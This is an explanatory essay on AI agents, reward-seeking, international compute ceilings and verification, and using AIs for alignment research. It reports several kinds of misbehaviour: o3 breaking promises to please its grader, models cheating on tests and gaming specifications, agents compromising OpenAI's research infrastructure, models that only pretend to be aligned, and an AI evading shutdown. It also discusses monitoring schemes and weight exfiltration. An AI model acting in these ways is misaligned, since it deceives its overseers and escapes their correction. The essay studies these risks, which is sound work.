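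The evidence supports Soares on single tasks, since models became more persistent as they got better at long tasks. But an agent's persistence may end with the task. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, but does nothing between games. Soares also claims, with less argument, that an AI may end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for or what its user asked for, much as humans invented contraception even though evolution selected them for having children. Such an aim could carry over from one task to the next, and researchers have begun to look for one.

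### Aims that nobody asked for

The most likely candidate is the reward itself. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to get a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour.

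The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They trained one copy of each version on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Every document set had to include both parties, because in preliminary experiments with only one, models had assumed that the others would agree with it.

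Each copy then faced a coding job that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the late version, the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by

(0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68,

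while for the early version the factor was about 2. More training had made the model much more sensitive to what it thought would score well.

Højmark and colleagues have evidence against the simpler explanation that late versions just absorb documents more readily. The evidence comes from harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

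The late o3 was also the more honest version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Reward-seeking can therefore look like excellent behaviour when the grader is good. The danger is in work that nobody grades, or that a grader judges by appearances. These results do not show how the finished o3 behaves, because companies give their products safety training.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps the results differ because o3's training was longer or more varied. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even when it is very rare at the start. This makes sense because working out what the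 grader rewards helps in every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind helps little in the others.

Most arguments about these pressures have been qualitative. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a way to measure them in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training methods. If developers could identify the pressure that produces reward-seeking, they could change the training instead of penalising each bad result, which might teach the model only what graders notice.

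Training can spread good traits too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were rewarded for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. They improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas they were trained in, and the improvement held up when people tried to undo it. This is encouraging, but benchmarks also grade behaviour, so a reward-seeking model might score just as well. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such evaluations.

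The o3 result is a bigger problem for the plan to build tools first than the sales figures are. A company can remove scaffolding it has added to a model. But if the company has trained the model on long tasks and the model now aims for a grader's approval, the model has a preference about the world even when it only answers questions.

### What could keep tools in use

Defenders of tools can answer the economic argument by saying that buyers who prefer agents don't always need them. A hospital that wants a diagnosis can have a doctor read the AI's answer before anyone acts on it, and in the alloy example the tool needed no more tests than the agent. Drexler goes further and expects narrow services to win on economic grounds, despite the benefits of agency. This reply shows that a society could do without many agents, but it does not help a company whose competitor uses them, or a trading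 firm that loses money whenever it waits for a person to decide.

One reply to the argument about intelligence is that scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model, can provide much of what an agent gains by choosing what to look up, how long to work and which experiment to run next. People can read that software, log every choice it makes and require approval for some of them. In 2023, most agents were chat models in a loop, and their agency lay largely in the scaffolding. The reply is weaker now that companies train the models themselves on long tasks, because some of the persistence is in the weights, where nobody can read it. Developers who want to rely on scaffolding they can inspect would have to give up part of that training, and their models would lose some ability.

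Law can also counter the economic pressure to build agents. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow their adoption, though he thinks the pressure will always be there. Governments phased out CFCs, which worked very well in refrigerators, because they damaged the ozone layer, and many countries forbid human reproductive cloning. But CFCs had good substitutes and few people wanted to clone themselves, while agents have millions of users and armies want them too. Gwern writes that the Pentagon long promised to keep a human in the decision to fire, yet by 2019 it was discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

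How well a ban on agents would hold depends on whether agents can learn things that tools can't. If agents only save their users time, a country that breaks the ban gains cheaper labour and faster work. If they also learn more, that country ends up with smarter AI than the countries that comply, and they have to worry about that.

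## Keeping AI at the intermediate level

A country that stays below an agreed ceiling on AI needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. It can't monitor their algorithms, because a researcher can memorise them and carry them across a border. But training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. Governments could track where the chips go, or manufacturers could build controls into them.

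Some rules are much harder to verify. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) outlines workable ways to check compliance with several kinds of AI agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. An army is unlikely to let a rival read the software in its drones. The main proposals for a ceiling therefore focus on the data centres where companies develop AI.

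### Limits on computing power

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes an international commission that would keep AI at the intermediate level through three limits on training compute. Developers would need a licence to exceed the lowest limit. Only GUARD, a joint research body run by the member countries, could train models above the middle one, and nobody could exceed the highest. The commission would lower the limits as algorithms improved, and a tribunal would settle disputes. GUARD would also give countries a reason to join, because those that stopped racing to develop AI themselves would share in the most advanced research still allowed.

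Aguirre proposes fixed numbers. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the speed limit equals about 100,000 of these chips. At that speed, a computer would use up the whole training allowance in

10²⁷ / 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

He would have the chips themselves enforce the limits. A chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new cryptographic permission, and stations at known locations could check roughly where it was by timing its replies to their signals. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the station.

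MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest scheme, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would need about five years to reach the banned level.

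Their limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's and well below what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2022. Companies could not train new models on anything like today's scale. The low limit leaves room for algorithms to improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then in about ten years a training run within the MIRI limit could produce what Aguirre's limit allows today. Scher and colleagues would slow this improvement by also restricting dangerous AI research. Such research is harder to police than chips because much of it takes only a few people and a small computer.

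### Plan A's deal with China

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal. In the scenario, Congress passes only minor AI laws in 2027, and AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election. The United States and China reach their deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months. The two governments start raising their shared ceiling on AI capabilities in the early 2030s, then pause at top-expert level from the mid-2030s until about 2040, or longer if nobody has solved alignment.

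China has two reasons to agree to a deal, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its leaders share some of the American fears about AI, and China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

The governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips. This is fairly easy because only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories can make them, and all are in the two countries or in places under their influence. Next, the governments find the existing chips. Most are in huge data centres, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The two governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.

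Without help from governments and manufacturers, people find far fewer chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 10–20% of the computing power in clusters of AI chips in early 2025, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Plan A's figure therefore depends on sales records and inspection access that outsiders do not have.

After locating the chips, auditors still have to find out what they are used for. A supplement to the scenario, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, separates data centres that only run approved models for customers from those where companies may train new ones. To check that a customer data centre isn't secretly training a model, auditors could record what goes in and out of each rack of chips and rerun a random sample on another machine. If they rerun a fraction f of all computations, the chance that n forbidden ones all escape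 the check is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If auditors rerun one in every 1,000 computations, the chance that they miss all of 5,000 forbidden ones is less than 1%. But they also have to recognise training, ideally without learning the company's secrets. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take another one or two years to develop.

The research centres are more dangerous, so Plan A would make almost everything in them public, including code, experiments and training methods. Model weights would stay secret. Outgoing data would be capped at about one megabyte per second, and anyone could read a copy of it. The cap alone would keep a model in for decades, as promised in the scenario, only if the model were several hundred terabytes. A 10-terabyte model could be sent out in about four months, so the safety of smaller models would depend on somebody noticing the theft in the public copy.

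Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, argued for this openness against co-authors who thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says a company visited once a month has a month to cheat between visits, and a few officials might mistake dangerous research for harmless work. If the logs are public, rival companies and foreign governments will look for violations too. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their competitors would get them immediately.

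The drawback of openness is that cheats can also read the algorithms. The supplement roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak with full openness, 47% if auditors publish only edited reports, and 14% if researchers have to stay inside the secure site. It still recommends openness because it considers bad decisions by regulators a greater concern than hidden projects.

If the deal breaks down, the United States and China could each destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's chips would need regular codes from the other to keep working. The United States would also build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, and China somewhere like Canada, where the rival could seize them without bombing either country's home territory. Kokotajlo is open to other host countries and thinks some might volunteer in return for money or influence.

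### What wears a ceiling down

Suppose a government hides the remaining 1.5% of the chips and uses them for a secret project. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. If this also holds in the other direction, a project with 1/67 of the compute is slower by a factor of about

67⁰·⁷ ≈ 19.

A computation that would take all the world's chips one year would take the hidden project 19 years. This fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the estimate becomes less reassuring each year, as chips and algorithms improve and the project copies published research.

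Some people fear that a few hidden chips will be enough to build superintelligence much sooner. Kokotajlo replies that they should then be even more afraid of having no deal, because if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the big companies could do it in months. This is a good argument for attempting an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would last.

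One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement predicted that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted governments to license AI researchers and punish them for publishing advances. Kokotajlo was open to stricter measures but worried about free speech and about the public's ability to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and could secretly use it. Secrecy would therefore only keep it from smaller groups, which are less able to break the deal than those two governments.

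Inspection also becomes harder when developers no longer need to put all their chips in one place. Clark (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had made training across separate data centres 100 times more efficient in its use of network capacity. Someone could use such methods to train a large model on many small clusters, none of which looks suspicious by itself. This is a reason to register small clusters, as the MIRI researchers propose.

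Even an agreement that nobody can secretly break may collapse for political reasons. Two successive treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the second in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years after it took effect before the United States left. If an AI agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts n years is

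0.95ⁿ.

That gives an agreement a 60% chance of lasting 10 years, a 36% chance of lasting 20 and an 8% chance of lasting 50. The 5% is invented, but even a fairly stable agreement would probably not last the 50 years that some people might want for alignment research.

If the deal broke down, the world could also be worse off than if nobody had made it. Plan A holds back algorithms but lets companies build more data centres. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. It calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Based on the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how compute affects research, a runaway process of AI improving AI that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

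The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this, but carrying it out would also hurt the country that does so. Suppose the United States breaks the deal in 2040. China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it can keep its own and join the race. The nuclear threat works because a country that attacks first expects retaliation, but here fear of retaliation discourages the country that is supposed to punish the cheat. China would also end up relatively weaker, because both countries keep their older chips in storage and the United States has far more of them. Forethought calculates that China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent a quick recovery, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy.

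Kokotajlo accepts that a country might not dare to do it. He replies that governments would hold back only if they thought the new AI was probably safe, which would still be better than today's race. This assumes governments judge the danger correctly, yet his biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

Forethought would rather stop building data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. If that failed, governments could still add chips later, but nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips once they were built. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but he prefers more chips because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and a safer design might need ten times as much compute. The choice depends on whether people trust governments more to destroy valuable machines in a crisis or to control ideas beforehand. The record of governments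 giving up valuable assets suggests that Forethought has the better starting point.

Plan A concludes that going too slowly is dangerous. The longer the ceiling lasts, the more time there is for a treaty to fail, a hidden project to catch up, or dangerous AI to become cheap enough for a university to train. It therefore recommends using the agreement within a decade or two. ControlAI's minimum of 20 years is at the upper end of that range. Kokotajlo says he would lean towards shutting down advanced AI development entirely if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

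His group has tested its ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises, in which people act as governments, companies and AIs. Around ten started with the United States and China committing to something like Plan A, and these ended much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the players only restricted compute and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Such games mostly reflect the players' beliefs, but they illustrate the danger that a plan relying on compute limits alone may achieve very little, even over a long wait.

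### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the world doesn't need to limit AI's capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can keep AI under control as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity, which transformed industry, but only over decades. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers.

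In their view, AI will spread at a similar pace because hospitals, courts and companies change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This gives people time to find failures and write rules. They also doubt that AI will become vastly better than people at everything that matters for power. In forecasting and persuasion, for example, they expect it to do little better than trained people with ordinary software. They think people can control capable systems with the methods already used for dangerous machines and untrustworthy employees, including audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs.

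Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose ceilings because a government that tries to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands has to watch everyone who might build it, and leaves the technology to a few organisations whose failure would then affect everybody. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance by repairing software before attackers can exploit it.

Their account of slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and factories but much weaker for AI companies, which can start using a new model the day they finish it and already leave most of their coding to AI. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a dangerous system could appear while most of the economy still uses old software. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to automate those jobs last.

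OpenAI's escaped models are evidence that ordinary precautions don't yet work, though not that people can't improve them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that the company found the failure and society survived it easily. But their approach can rely on such repairs for long only if AI keeps failing in ways that people notice in time. A ceiling would sacrifice a great deal and prevent little if they are right about that, but if they are wrong, societies that followed their advice would have no agreement ready when they needed one.

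### If nobody can stop the race

Others accept that superintelligence is dangerous but think rivalry makes any ceiling impossible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that good inspections can't settle a dispute over relative power. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as a way to keep China behind.

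A government could also sign in bad faith. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario, too low to be worth the attempt. A commenter on its blog replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down even if the secret project failed. Catching the project early would remove much of this advantage, but nobody can guarantee early detection.

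These objections make a full agreement unlikely. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. But countries can slow down without first agreeing on everything. Kokotajlo now regrets that his scenario waits for China. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because an offer is more believable from a government that has already made a sacrifice.

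The usual objection to a country slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. Kokotajlo thinks the effect would be small, because Chinese companies get many of their ideas from American ones by copying public products, training on the outputs of American models and, he assumes, spying. Slowing American research would therefore slow Chinese research too. This would help only for a while, because Chinese companies would have less left to copy as they approached the lead, and the United States would then have a greater need for an agreement.

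### How much time politicians have

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most ambitious attempt to write a limit on AI capability into American law, but it had not passed by early December 2026. According to Reason, Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would avoid many of the disputes about what counts as superintelligence and would address the process most likely to push AI past the limit.

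Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in Transformer, judged that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. There is support inside the industry too. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

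The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave little time for any of this. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July he gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, shortened the timelines much more. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

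Forecasts that change this fast may change again, and the main evidence for the latest one is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single company. But if the latest forecast is roughly right, Plan A's timetable is already out of date. It has a deal with China in 2029, but the team behind the plan now expects the critical step two years earlier. Even the equipment for checking such a deal might not be ready until 2028.

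A cruder limit could start sooner. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to spend 80% of their computing budget on serving customers and only 20% on research and training, compared with perhaps half today. Officials could check this by seeing roughly what each data centre was doing, without having to understand the research. He guesses that the limit would slow progress by 25 to 50%, so a year's worth of progress would take 16 months to two years. The extra four to twelve months is less time than the verification equipment is likely to need.

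## Using controlled AI to solve alignment

A limit that delays superintelligence by a few months, or a treaty that lasts a decade, makes it safer only if researchers use the time to learn how to align it. Under Plan A, vast numbers of expert-level AIs would do most of this research in guarded data centres during a pause. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would forbid much of that research, because one of its safety conditions bans AIs from improving AIs.

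### Whether AIs should work on AI

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that every other safeguard depends on this ban, because people can't follow improvements at machine speed. The ban covers what ControlAI calls "found systems", AIs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. It would have stopped GPT-4 from contributing considerably to GPT-5. Companies could still use AI to design chips or transcribe AI developers' meetings, and Miotti would leave borderline cases to the courts.

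One reader of *A Narrow Path* replied that the rule was still fairly onerous, because nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found systems. The rule has become more onerous since then. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading labs now code entirely through AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one AI post-trained another with little guidance. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text.

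The AI Futures Project worries more that the pause will end before anyone has solved alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He thinks a billion honest AIs, as capable as human researchers but thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly solve it in a few years. ControlAI can accept slower progress because it sets no date for superintelligence, and it wants people to use the time to develop a science of intelligence. Both groups want to prevent a runaway process of AI improving AI, but they disagree about whether governments can let AIs do safety research without starting one.

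That depends partly on whether safety research can be kept apart from research that makes AI more capable, and some of it can. For example, today's models do much of their reasoning in written words, which people can read. Kokotajlo imagines a model that reasons in internal numbers instead and is five times as efficient. Developers who kept the written reasoning would have a safer but less capable model.

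Other safety work also makes models more useful. Kokotajlo thinks companies probably still train models on some coding exercises that nobody can solve as intended, which leaves cheating as the only way to earn the reward. Removing those exercises should make a model both more honest and better at programming. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the AI Futures Project's notes on alignment recommend making AIs better at safety work relative to their general ability, but a decent fraction of such improvements may do more harm than good because they raise other abilities too.

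It is even harder to separate automated safety researchers from automated AI researchers in general. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and the reverse is also true. A government could therefore regulate only what such a system works on, and companies would have an incentive to call their work safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how readily computing power moves to whatever the rules still allow. In August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Plan A would make the research public so that outsiders can see what it is for. ControlAI's ban would be easier to enforce,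 but it would give up the AI help that Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs.

### The circle

People want AI to help with alignment because they don't know how to make a very capable AI trustworthy. But then they don't know whether they can trust the AIs helping them. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem".

An AI could deliberately produce alignment research with a hidden flaw. It could also try its best and still produce bad research that looks good. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth have both raised this second worry, which *Training AI to do alignment research* summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people train an AI to do research that they can't do themselves, it may learn to repeat their mistakes in polished form. People have an advantage because they only need to grade the research, but the essay warns that this advantage might be small.

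OpenAI adopted the idea as policy in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the main technical problems within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists the plan among the approaches that "seem to be not entirely hopeless". Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic and still thinks AIs should do this work. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

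Under Plan A, researchers try to break the circle by trusting the AIs only a little at a time. They start by assuming the AIs are misaligned, and rely on guards and on monitoring by other companies' AIs. They then change the training, see how the AIs change, and examine what goes on inside them. Kokotajlo expects that, with enough time and money, this would produce AIs that really are honest, though nobody could guarantee that they would stay honest in an unfamiliar situation. Those AIs would look for a more robust solution, perhaps a new kind of system whose behaviour people can prove things about. If they found none, governments could extend the pause.

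According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail earlier, with officials approving AIs that only seem aligned and everything afterward resting on that mistake. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would probably succeed if people carried it out really well, but he doubts they will, so his overall view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

Events at OpenAI in July 2026 support MIRI's objection. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An automated alignment researcher would run its experiments on similar infrastructure. If it could tamper with that infrastructure, people would have to doubt its experimental results as well as its conclusions.

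### Work that people can check

The usual way to avoid this circularity is to give AIs work that is easier to check than to do. If an AI claims to have found a way past a monitoring system, people can try it. If it writes a program that detects lies, they can test the program on statements they know to be false. Plan A relies on this in its early stages, when a human expert could recognise the right behaviour on the tasks AIs are given.

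Checking has to be very accurate when good ideas are rare. Let s be the share of proposals that are sound, a the chance that reviewers accept a sound one, and b the chance that they accept an unsound one. The unsound share of what they accept is

(1 − s)b / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose AIs produce 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 20 would work, and reviewers judge 90% of each kind correctly. They accept 18 that would work and 98 that wouldn't, so about 84% of the accepted proposals would fail. If training on human approval has taught the AIs to write convincingly, reviewers accept more proposals that wouldn't work, and an even larger share of the accepted proposals would fail.

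Reviewers will also be scarce. A billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in a year. If 10,000 people checked it, each would have to check ten million researcher-years of work. The AI Futures Project's notes, which concern a company with a lead of at most a year, therefore treat human understanding as the likely bottleneck. Smarter AIs would not speed up the research, because people would have to understand the results so far before letting the AIs go further.

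AIs could check each other's work, but that only helps if people trust the checkers. The notes describe a drastic alternative called whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated minds could work at the speed of AI, so people would not have to rely on an AI's judgement where results are hard to check. The notes include a very low-confidence guess that this would take three to five years of enormous effort with the help of powerful AIs.

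Some alignment questions have no practical test. For example, the only way to test whether a method that works on human-level AI will also work on superintelligence is to build the superintelligence. Answering such questions takes careful reasoning about concepts, and a reader of Plan A doubted that AIs would be good enough at philosophy to do it. A co-author, writing on the Alignment Forum for the AI Futures Project, agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished they had thought about it more carefully. The co-author mainly hoped that many people would have years to work on the problem with roughly human-level AIs.

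### Proofs and honest judges

If a machine can check a proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Aguirre thinks mathematical proof may be one of the few safety guarantees that are strong enough. AI's recent record in mathematics suggests that it could find proofs no human would.

But a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. An AI might prove that its successor shuts down whenever it receives the shutdown signal, but a successor that locks its operators out of the control room also satisfies this statement, because the signal never arrives. A proof reduces what must be checked from a whole research programme to one statement, but getting that statement right may be as hard as solving the original problem.

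ARIA, the British government agency that runs a research programme on AI with such guarantees, changed the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), early on for a related reason. It had planned to look for applications last, but after feedback it moved that work forward so that the people building the tools would know what users needed.

A system like Bengio's Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true without having goals, could judge other AIs. Developers could ask it how likely a new model is to be aligned, given everything they have observed. Suppose the odds are even at first, an aligned model passes a certain safety test 99% of the time, and a model that is only pretending passes it 95% of the time. After a pass, an honest judge would put the probability that the model is aligned at

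0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%.

Developers who had taken the pass as good news would learn that their test was nearly worthless. But the judge can't make up for evidence that nobody has collected, and people would first need good reasons to trust the judge. Its advantage is that its task is narrower than a researcher's, since it only has to estimate, not invent anything.

Even a trustworthy AI might make a mistake when it builds its successor. Kokotajlo hopes for a "chain of trust", in which each generation designs a better one. If each has a probability q of passing on the right aims, the chance that n successors in a row do so is

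qⁿ.

If q is 99%, the chance that all 20 generations succeed is about 82%. Raising that chance to 99% would require each step to succeed about 99.95% of the time. The odds are better if later generations can notice and repair earlier mistakes, which is why the AI Futures Project, in its notes, looks for AIs that are wise and competent as well as aligned.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people do. This fear could slow a misaligned AI's self-improvement if it had not solved alignment. But if it had, it could give the successor its own aims and tell people that the successor shared their aims.

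### How well AI does research

In the second half of 2026, two groups measured in different ways how good AIs are at AI research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in November its agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

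These are real tasks from OpenAI's own researchers, so the figures are more relevant than most benchmarks. According to the company's September report, an AI classifier judged success by comparing each session's results with what the researchers had asked for, and it left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Among the successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

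Leaving out cases with uncertain outcomes is sensible for measuring progress in coding, but those cases matter most in alignment research. Success at short tasks also doesn't guarantee success at a project. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, and an agent working without help has an independent 46% chance of completing each, it will finish the project about 2% of the time.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents were given two questions from unpublished research, so they could not look up the answers, and the original authors of that research judged the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. The study came from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, and its co-authors recorded their predictions before the agents started, according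 to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Recording predictions in advance guards against deciding afterwards that the result was obvious.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. But the judges had already worked on the same questions, so they knew where an attempt was likely to go wrong. Nobody has that knowledge about the unsolved parts of alignment, so reviewers would be more likely to accept a bad paper there.

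Agents do better when success is a single number, but they also find ways to cheat. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 excelled both at the task and at specification gaming, which means satisfying a task's wording while defeating its purpose.

Controlled AI can therefore already help with the parts of alignment that have a clear test, such as looking for holes in monitoring systems, as long as people check for cheating. People hope it will help with the rest, but it mostly hasn't yet. The agents' success rate doubled in seven months, so lack of skill may not hold them back for long. If they become better researchers before they stop cheating, the cheating will be harder to find.

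Kirgis and colleagues' method could show which is happening. Alignment researchers could hold back some of their findings, give AIs the questions those findings answer, and compare the answers and how confidently the AIs present them. The test would be worth repeating with every new model, though it can cover only questions that people have already answered.

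## Dangers that remain when humans keep control

If researchers overcome the cheating, and a powerful AI does what its operators ask, stays within its limits and stops when told, it is still only as safe as its operators. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre points out that a rich criminal could already hire chemists to design a new weapon, but would have to find a team and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. An AI tool provides the same skill without anyone who might refuse or call the police. Other people's unwillingness to help has always limited what criminals, tyrants and companies can do, and an obedient AI weakens that limit.

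### Misuse

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that misuse would remain a problem even if people learned to control AI. The stronger AlphaFold he imagines, covering most of chemistry and biology, would not harm anyone on its own, but malicious users could use it to help develop new pathogens that kill millions. Developers can't simply remove the dangerous ability, because it is often also the useful one. For example, a drug company can use a model that predicts which molecules damage the liver to avoid those molecules, but a poisoner could use the same model to find them.

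Miotti would restrict access. An international laboratory would build the riskiest systems under tight security and release only what it had proved safe, in some cases only to the governments of member countries. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a system for mass murder. If all eight billion people had it, about 800 would try. If only 50,000 researchers had it, and they were no more trustworthy than anyone else, the chance that any of them would try would be about 0.5%. Aguirre also wants strict limits on public release, because people who can modify a model can usually remove its safety measures.

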